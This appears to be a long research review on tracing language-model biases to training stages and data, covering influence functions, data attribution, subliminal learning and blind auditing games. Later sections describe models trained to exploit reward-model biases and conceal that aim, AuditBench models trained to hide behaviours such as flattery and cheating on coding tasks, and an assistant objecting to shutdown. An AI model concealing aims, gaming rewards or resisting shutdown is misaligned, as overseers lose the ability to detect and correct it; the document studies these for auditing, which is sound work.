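All three Western models moved against China. If we count that as a move towards the developer's own region, then six of the seven models, all but Yi, moved towards their developer's country or region. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032. The change in Qwen is very clear, but with only seven developers, the general pattern is suggestive at best.

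Two of the six cases are also doubtful. The base version of GLM behaved unlike all the others, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training had already included some instruction data. The base version of France's Mistral put almost no probability on either permitted answer. Mistral's chat version was biased against its home country in English, at −1.46, and its score became positive, at +0.45, only when the prompt was in French.

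Qwen's preference for China did not depend on facts about the country. When Bladon and Bent invented country names, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. Telling Qwen to be as neutral as possible reduced the preference from 3.09 to 1.37 on one of the two questions. The preference was also weaker, at 0.84, when Qwen first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning.

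### Why the two conclusions can both be right

A preference for one country and a tendency to anchor on irrelevant numbers may come from different stages of training. Developers have commercial and legal reasons to care how a chatbot discusses their government, but few would write a policy on anchoring. Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any developer intended the shifts. They might also be side effects of training for something else, such as harmlessness.

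The two studies also made different comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues used cross-tuning and traced the belief bias to pretraining, because its direction depended on the base model. If they had only compared their models before and after fine-tuning, the bias would have seemed to come from fine-tuning, since the base models hardly showed it. Bladon and Bent did not do the corresponding swap, which would be to train Mistral's base model on Alibaba's post-training data. If that model then favoured China, the evidence that post-training causes the bias would be much stronger.

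A base model may also have preferences that a forced choice doesn't bring out. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training might only make an existing preference measurable. Qwen's base model put 99.8% of its probability on the two permitted answers, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it wasn't following the answer format. But a model can follow the format while its answer depends little on the question. Bladon and Bent also call the base models "near-neutral", which is generous, since the scores for the six they include go as low as −0.73, or odds of about 2 to 1 against China.

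Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for a hidden preference of this kind inside base models. They counted how often misleading cues, like the hints in the experiments on stated reasons, made a model abandon a correct answer. In four of five model families, the base model almost never did. Llama 3.1's base model did so 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for its post-trained version. In Olmo 2, which they tested at four published stages, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, by far the largest change between stages.

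Gupta and colleagues tested whether the base models registered the cues without acting on them. They gave the base models the prompts on which the post-trained versions had either followed the cue or resisted it, and checked whether the base models' activations could separate the two groups. Because question difficulty alone could separate the groups, the researchers repeated the test with the cues removed. Including the cues raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09 across the four model families. The susceptibility therefore seems to arise largely in post-training, although the base models showed a clearer trace of one cue, an explicit suggestion by the user.

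Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of models from all stages of training for stereotypes. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills, and later stages changed it only slightly. Early on, the model also tended to prefer stereotyped word pairings more strongly if they occurred together more often in the pretraining text.

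Yahia and colleagues also moved activations between models. They scrambled the word for the social group in a sentence, which disrupted the model's stereotyped preference, and then restored a single activation. An activation from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as the post-trained model's own activation did, and the reverse was also true. The base and post-trained models apparently represent these stereotypes in much the same way. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result for Olmo 3, where the distribution of neurons linked to social bias hardly changed over eight post-training checkpoints.

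Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining. Their evidence supports this for associations between words, but not necessarily for the decisions a model makes. Their test compares the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten sentences, which is very close to what it does in pretraining. Post-training mainly changes how a model replies to requests, so a test in which the model doesn't reply could miss much of its effect.

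### Gender and occupation in the Olmo models

Studies of the open Olmo models show that two aspects of the same bias can come from different stages. For *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues examined Dolma, the text collection used to pretrain the first Olmo model. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words, led by "homemaker" at 84.8%.

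Thaler and colleagues then had three versions of the model write more than 3 million short texts about people in these jobs. The base model's texts followed the pattern in Dolma but exaggerated the shortage of women. On average, the share of texts about women was 8.5 percentage points below the share in the data. After supervised fine-tuning it was 10.5 points above, and after preference training 27.1 points above.

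This increase varied widely by type of job. In the final model, women's share exceeded the share in Dolma by 51.8 points for jobs in the sciences but by only 7.1 for installation and repair. Post-training had raised the number of women overall but left much of the stereotype that certain jobs are for men. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the base model completed statements while the other versions answered questions.

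In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed Olmo 3 through four stages of training. At each stage, they asked the model for a story about a worker without specifying the worker's gender, and recorded the gender in the story. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The margins of error overlap, so only the initial increase is well established. Carpenters and mechanics were overwhelmingly male at every stage, and secretaries and nurses were mostly female.

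Post-training is the main reason the final model writes about so many women, while its tendency to make the secretary a woman and the carpenter a man comes mainly from pretraining.

### What remains unknown once the stage is known

Finding that a bias appeared in supervised fine-tuning does not reveal what in the fine-tuning data produced it. Gadhia and colleagues had the full dataset, in which female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and most mentions of the 15 occupations they studied were linked to men. Neither fact explains why the odds of a woman appearing in the model's output more than doubled. Simple counts also failed to explain one of Thaler and colleagues' results. The fine-tuning data linked installation and repair jobs slightly more often with women than with men, yet women appeared in those jobs less often in the fine-tuned model's text than in Dolma. Researchers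 need other methods to trace a bias to particular documents, and outsiders rarely get to see the rewards used in training.

Even the name of a stage can mislead, because developers use the same technique on very different data. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) uses a prompt in which a user says a coin flip will decide between a harmless request and a harmful one. The prompt ends just before the result. Most base models give the two sides roughly equal probability, but many chat models give a higher probability to the side that leads to the harmless request.

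In the Instruct version of Olmo 3.1, this preference appeared during preference training. The Think version of Olmo 3, which specialises in long reasoning, went through the same stages but never developed it. Its preference data ranked reasoning by a stronger model above reasoning by a weaker one, whereas the data for the Instruct version ranked replies in conversations. Identifying preference training as the stage therefore only partly explains where the preference came from. A decisive experiment would keep the base model fixed and vary the post-training recipe, as *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) recommends.

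The stages are also not fully separate. The one exception in Gupta and colleagues' study was Qwen 2.5, whose base model followed misleading cues more often than its post-trained version. Alibaba had used earlier chat models to filter Qwen 2.5's pretraining data and write some of it, so behaviors those models learned in post-training may have passed into Qwen 2.5 during pretraining. Several stages can also contribute to the same bias. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the data for every Olmo 2 training stage it sampled, by about 3 to 1 in pretraining and 12 to 1 in supervised fine-tuning. If the finished model leans left, any one of several stages could have been enough to cause it.

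For this reason, it may make no sense to say that a bias is, for example, 70% due to pretraining. Olmo fine-tuned on Flan had a belief bias score of −0.23. Without fine-tuning, Olmo scored 0.04, so fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.27. T5 fine-tuned on the same Flan data scored 0.10, so using Olmo instead lowered the score by 0.33. Each difference is larger than the whole bias, so they can't be treated as shares of it. The bias depends on the combination of base model and fine-tuning data.

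An investigator can still make a precise claim by stating the comparison, for example that training this base model on Flan lowered its score by 0.27. The comparison requires access to the base model, which most companies don't release for their leading products. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured loan applicants from minority religions, but only Anthropic could have run the same applications through versions of the model from earlier in its training.

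## Tracing a bias to particular training data

Even if researchers know that a bias appeared in preference training, hundreds of thousands of examples could have caused it. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour. Most of them do this by estimating how the model would differ if the example had been absent from its training data.

The direct way to measure how a training example contributes to a bias is to remove that example and retrain the model. Testing every example this way would require a separate training run for each, which is impractical for a large model. Researchers therefore estimate each example's effect from the trained model, and sometimes check these estimates by removing a whole group of examples and retraining.

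### How influence functions work

Influence functions, which come from statistics, use calculus instead of retraining the model. Suppose a model has weights θ and *n* training examples. The loss L(*z*, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example *z*, and training has found the weights θ\* that minimize the average loss.

To see what example *z*ₖ contributed, add ε L(*z*ₖ, θ) to the average loss, where ε is a small number. Setting ε to −1/*n* cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At the best weights, the slope of the total loss is zero in every direction:

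(1/*n*) Σ ∇L(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(*z*ₖ, θ) = 0

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. When ε moves away from zero, the weights have to shift to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε gives the size of that shift:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(*z*ₖ, θ\*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*ₖ, θ\*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, a small push from one example moves the weights a long way in that direction.

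Now let φ be the output we want to explain, such as the log-odds that the model rejects an applicant. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the gradient of φ, and setting ε to −1/*n*, gives

change in φ from removing *z*ₖ ≈ (1/*n*) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*ₖ, θ\*)

The smallest possible case is a model with a single weight θ that predicts ten numbers, two of them 1 and eight of them 0. With the loss ½(*x* − θ)², the best θ is the mean, 0.2. The gradient for a 1 is θ − *x* = −0.8, the Hessian is 1, and φ is θ itself. The formula gives an estimated change in the mean of (1/10) × (−0.8) = −0.080 when a single 1 is removed. The actual change is −0.089, since the mean of the remaining nine numbers is 1/9.

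The estimate is about 10% too small because it uses the curvature from before the removal. The error grows with the number of examples removed. When both 1s are removed, the two estimates add up to a fall of 0.160, but the mean falls by 0.200.

### From ten numbers to 52 billion weights

For a model with 52 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models of this size. The largest models anyone had applied them to before had 300 million weights.

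EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The two small matrices have two million entries in total, and it is enough to invert each one separately. EK-FAC also corrects the scale. It was about as accurate as the older estimation method and orders of magnitude faster.

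In one test, Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that contributed most to an assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top texts included a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal asks the crew why they have to leave. So if a large model rates job applicants lower for employment gaps, the texts responsible may not mention employment gaps.

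A bias may also come from a great many texts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the same research, reports that a small fraction of the data accounts for most of the influence on a typical answer, but that the influence of any single text is still tiny.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in a neural network, and that earlier studies found influence functions predict the effects of real retraining poorly. Influence functions better predict the effects of a small adjustment around the finished weights, and the researchers tested their estimates only against such adjustments. They also studied only pretraining data and could search only a fraction of it.

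### Finding the same words

Searching for training documents that contain the same words as the model's output takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a system that does this for Olmo models across their entire training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The system finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. A keyword formula then ranks the documents by relevance. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer because the system has already sorted the whole collection alphabetically from every starting point in the text.

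This is useful for checking where a claim or phrase may come from. When Olmo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system displayed documents containing the same words. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. If a model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is "a lack of recent experience", thousands of documents may contain that phrase, and deleting all of them might not change the rejection. A document that affected the decision might not share any phrases with the explanation.

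### Checking the scores by retraining

To test whether influence functions find the right examples, researchers need cases where they already know which examples matter. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) created such cases by training small models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that had a certain property. For instance, they removed sentences with words like "himself" and tested whether the model still preferred "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". They then took only the test sentences that the model trained on the full text got right and the other model got wrong, and checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential had the removed property.

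With the best of three approximations, the share reached 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for those with "himself" and related words. A plain keyword search scored 100% on this second group. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" also contains evidence that "boy" goes with masculine words.

Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Removing such sentences from the training data had surprisingly little effect. In the model trained on general text, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by 3.7 percentage points, from 18.8%. The models evidently got many of their right answers from indirect evidence, or from a general tendency to favour certain answers.

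These models were small, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained each one with a single random seed. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) retrained a larger model, Olmo 3 7B, 12 times for each experiment. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

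Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore helped identify which examples mattered, even though every example was bad advice. But most of the misalignment remained after the most influential 20% were removed.

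Paulo and colleagues could not establish what made some examples more influential. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than using the scores. The ranking also depended on the model. For career and educational advice, scores from two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. An investigator therefore can't safely use a small open model to work out which documents biased somebody else's model.

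### Attributing a trait instead of one answer

An ordinary influence function explains a particular piece of text, including details unrelated to the bias. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo et al., 2026), a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and freedom-of-speech laws. The influence function linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

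Concept Influence replaces the answer in the formula with a direction **v** in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy:

influence of *z* on the trait = ∇*f*ᵥ(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ\*)

Here *f*ᵥ(*x*) is the strength of the trait in the model's activations on the test text *x*. For the revenge answer, this version linked the trait to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

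Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each made up half of harmless examples and half of bad ones, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured the trait again. On all four datasets, selecting examples with Concept Influence changed the trait more predictably than selecting them with ordinary influence functions. A model trained on the whole insecure-code dataset had an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, while one trained on only the most influential examples scored about ten times higher.

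A faster method ignores the Hessian and the gradients and measures only how strongly each training example activates the trait direction. It took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. The faster method sometimes failed completely when the training data looked nothing like the trait, as when mistakes in school maths made a model more "evil".

On a real collection of assistant conversations, though, the shortcut did best. Training on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but an "evil" score of 0.8. This is an impressive reduction in data, but the "evil" score is only 1.5 points lower on a 100-point scale.

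### A bias traced to mislabelled preferences

The clearest success on data that nobody had tampered with comes from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri. They noticed that Olmo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but complied after preference training if the request also contained a formatting instruction. For example, after preference training the model agreed to spread false information about a competitor in "no more than 50 words", but still refused when the request had no word limit.

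In this report's terms, the formatting instruction is the input cue and preference training is the stage. To find the data responsible, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 requests and ran the new, compliant answer and the old refusal to each through the earlier version of the model. For each request, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, then averaged these differences over all the requests. They computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched this average in direction.

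At the top of the ranking were examples in which the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused it. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated preference training:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
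| Remove answers from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Swapping the answers slightly lowered the model's score on a maths test, but the other two changes did not. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini rate every example. Removing 30,000 pairs also worked better with this ranking than with either alternative, though the alternatives worked better for the smallest removals.

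A developer would want this kind of answer about a bias against employment gaps. It identifies the examples and the models that wrote them, and the developer can confirm it by retraining. It also shows that the preference labels were at fault. A search for offensive documents alone would have missed this, because the same prompts with the labels reversed would have taught the model to refuse.

### When removing the data changes little

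In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, describe how they expected similar success with a model's ordinary habits and didn't get it. They started from Olmo 3 7B after midtraining and fine-tuned an adapter on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the data that Ai2 had used for supervised fine-tuning. Then they chose seven behaviours that were more common in the fine-tuned model:

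- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each behaviour, the researchers scored every document with four kinds of attribution method: EK-FAC, a probe for the behaviour, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a language model that read each document and rated its likely influence. They removed the top-scoring 10% of documents, retrained the adapter, and asked the new model 100 questions about the behaviour. They repeated this with the top 25% removed. For comparison, they also removed the same number of documents at random.

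Removing the selected documents had little effect on most behaviours, including the liberal lean, and no method beat random removal on most of them. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", so a 10% cut could have removed all of them. After the cut, the model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often.

One probe seemed to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But that training run had failed to turn the model into a proper assistant, and the rest of the model's behavior was also much the same as before fine-tuning.

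Rosser and Lee also tried changing the documents instead of removing them. When they deleted all the asterisks that mark bold type in the training data, the share of answers with bold type did not fall. When they trained the model only on coding problems, it still developed a liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Searching the fine-tuning data for political documents would therefore not have revealed the source of the lean, at least for this model.

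Refusal was the exception. It decreased when Rosser and Lee removed the documents that the probe or the language-model judge had selected. Training on coding problems alone did not produce refusal, but it came back when they added the selected documents.

### Why filtering failed there and worked elsewhere

One possible explanation is that the methods were bad at finding the right documents. To check this, Rosser and Lee trained a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, which produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose half the documents for removal.

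| Method of choosing documents | Risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |

Most of the methods clearly worked here, so weak methods can't fully explain the failure on ordinary habits. But EK-FAC did little better than chance. It removed more of the risky advice than comparing activations did, but left twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter much more than others.

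Another explanation is redundancy. Suppose a model's output is the largest of the ten numbers from the earlier example, rather than their mean. Removing one of the two 1s leaves the output at 1, so each has an individual effect of zero, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Similarly, if thousands of documents each weakly encourage a habit, the 75% or 90% left after a removal may be more than enough to teach it. In one test, Rosser and Lee removed more and more documents, and the habit of presenting both sides declined at about the same rate whether the documents were chosen by the judge or at random, as we would expect if the influence were spread throughout the data.

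Rosser and Lee instead lean towards the view that fine-tuning mostly doesn't teach these habits. The model may already have learned an assistant character, including its politics and manners, from the instructions and reasoning samples in its midtraining data, and almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers could bring that character out. In support of this, starting the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay" moved it towards the fine-tuned model on nearly every behaviour without further training, and closed the gap entirely on several.

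The habit of validating feelings doesn't fit either account neatly. A gap remained after the "Okay" test, so some of the habit seems to come from fine-tuning, yet removing the obvious documents didn't reduce it. When Rosser and Lee started from a pre-midtraining version of the model, removing 10% of the documents did reduce it somewhat. Midtraining is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

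The experiment also only roughly imitated real fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee's model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version of Olmo 3 that Ai2 released. A change in how often the model acted as an assistant could easily hide a modest effect on one of its habits.

The successful studies had easier targets. The bad advice came from a separate dataset and taught the model something it had hardly done before. Xiao and Aranguri studied a behaviour that reversed what the model had done one stage earlier, and their training examples came in pairs that isolated the difference between complying and refusing. Refusal was also the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. So attribution seems to work best when one training stage teaches something new through a recognisable group of examples. A penalty for employment gaps might meet that condition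 if it came from a company's records of past hiring decisions. If it came from the way the base model already portrays a recruiter, deleting fine-tuning documents would probably do little to remove it.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The documents responsible for a bias can be impossible to recognise by reading them, even when they form a distinct group. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a "teacher" model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. The team's article in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that the student picks up the teacher's trait even after any references to it are removed from the data.

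Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes only between models that share a base model. This suggests that the signal depends on how a particular network's weights link the numbers to everything else the network does, and isn't a code that any careful reader could learn to decipher. According to one hypothesis, raising the probability of certain number tokens unavoidably raises the probability of unrelated words such as "owl".

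Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They repeated the experiment with open-weight models, using 10,000 lists of three-digit numbers for each animal. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters, though the exact size varied with the animal, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate rose to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% when it used none.

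Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, because many developers fine-tune models with this kind of adapter. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to Nature Asia, however, the experiments used simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and nobody yet knows how more complex ones might spread.

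Subliminal learning is a serious problem for any search by content. A keyword search for "owl" would find nothing in the number lists, and a language model asked to rate each list's connection with owls would have no basis for rating one above another. The same could apply when a company trains a new model on maths solutions written by an older, biased one, so a search that found nothing suspicious would not prove the solutions harmless.

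Finding the trace that the signal leaves requires the models as well as the data. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, who compared the teacher's and the student's predictions for each token in the training data. When they left out the tokens on which the two models disagreed, the trait no longer passed to the student. Recording which model wrote each document would also help, since a base model shared by the teacher and the student is a warning sign whatever the document contains.

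### How far the methods agree

An investigator might hope to gain confidence in a result by checking whether several attribution methods point to the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's activations or attention patterns, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

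Methods agreed moderately well with others of the same kind but little with those of a different kind. For instance, rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity of meaning. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. It was mostly below 65% for methods of different kinds, except when one measured shared words and the other measured similarity of meaning.

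Two methods can agree on most pairs of documents and still produce different full rankings. Adding an approximate Hessian to a gradient method changed the overall ranking a great deal, but usually didn't change which of two documents it rated as more important. This may be why methods with very different rankings sometimes select data about equally well.

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is right, and Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models to find out. Agreement between methods of the same kind is also weak evidence, because they may share errors. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they already want to make about the data. For example, a developer who blames a bias on forum posts could probably find a method that ranks forum posts highly. Retraining the model without those posts would test the claim, provided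 the developer also retrains it without an equal number of random documents for comparison.

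## Blind tests on models with planted biases

When an investigator finds no biases in a model, the model may have none or the search may have missed them. In an ordinary audit, the investigator can't tell which, because nobody has a list of the model's actual biases. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test that avoids this problem. One group of researchers trains a tendency into a model, and a second group, who don't know what it is, tries to find it. The first group can then score the answer.

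### The auditing game of 2025

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they invented 52 biases that the reward models used to score responses might have. One was giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even when it didn't suit the dish. They trained a version of Claude to exploit these biases for higher scores and to hide this aim from anyone who asked about it.

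Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. These accounts don't give each team's time, but Marks spoke of people spending "a few days" on such audits, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours.

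One successful technique was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The Assistant had been trained to conceal its aim, but the simulated user sometimes revealed that aim. Researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active when the hidden aim was relevant, even on innocent questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind review, says that success relied heavily on the samples of training data.

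The game can't show how much each kind of access contributed, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data. Human teams also can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse elsewhere. The training data was also unusually helpful, since it included documents that described the biases outright.

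### What the rebuilt model could say about its training

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that outsiders could study it, as described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They first trained it on documents describing the 52 biases. Then they trained it on pairs of responses, favouring the response in each pair that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of this second stage. Finally, they trained the model to hide what it was doing.

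The model also exploited the five omitted biases, which it had only read about. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.

Before the final stage, the model could even name the training process behind its behaviour. When a user asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it attributed this to a bias in the reward models used to train it. This was correct, but the model had read documents about exactly that bias, so its answer could have come from them rather than from insight into its own behaviour. After the final stage, it answered the same question by saying it found the odds format helpful.

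Having the rebuilt model write the user's message no longer revealed its secret aim. A sparse autoencoder gave a better clue, a feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it read the training documents about the biases. In the original Llama, however, this feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new auditing game, and they aren't sure that finding the feature would have led an auditor to the aim.

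### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Testing a method on only one model gives limited evidence of how well it works. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours are biases triggered by a specific cue in the input. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Other behaviours are more general, such as flattering every user.

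The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit it, either with examples of good concealment alone or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Before this second round of training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1% respectively, as Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work.

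An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and most included one extra tool. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
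| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the investigator has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. For the model that praises Anthropic staff, the agent rarely found the bias through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder concealment training.

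Without the helper model, these techniques were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent neglected them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. The agent also misread good evidence. In a model that cheats on impossible coding tasks, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

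Pushing the activations towards honesty hindered the agent because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued them. An investigator who relies on a model's reports of its own faults therefore has to allow for false reports as well as omissions.

### Training an adapter to make models describe themselves

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make confessions more useful by training for them. Their method has four steps:

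1. Start with one model, M, and fine-tune many copies, each with its own known behaviour. For the main tests, there were about 600 copies. One always chose the cheapest home, for instance, and another played down fire risks.
2. Write a first-person description of each copy's behaviour, to serve as the right answer to questions such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.
3. Train a single new adapter, A, that makes every copy give its own description when attached to it.
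4. Collect reports from copies that step 3 did not use, have another model score their accuracy, and train the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones.

If Δᵢ is the set of weight changes that gave copy *i* its behaviour, step 3 minimises

L(A) = − average of log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, M + Δᵢ + A)

where *x* is a question and *y*ᵢ is the correct description for that copy. Only A changes during this step. Since the same adapter has to produce different answers to the same questions, it can't succeed by memorising one description. The answer has to depend on Δᵢ.

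Shenoy and colleagues then attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which were not used in its training. With the adapter as its extra tool, the investigating agent found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that used the models' internals. The lead over the next-best method is uncertain, because the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained not to reveal their hidden behaviour.

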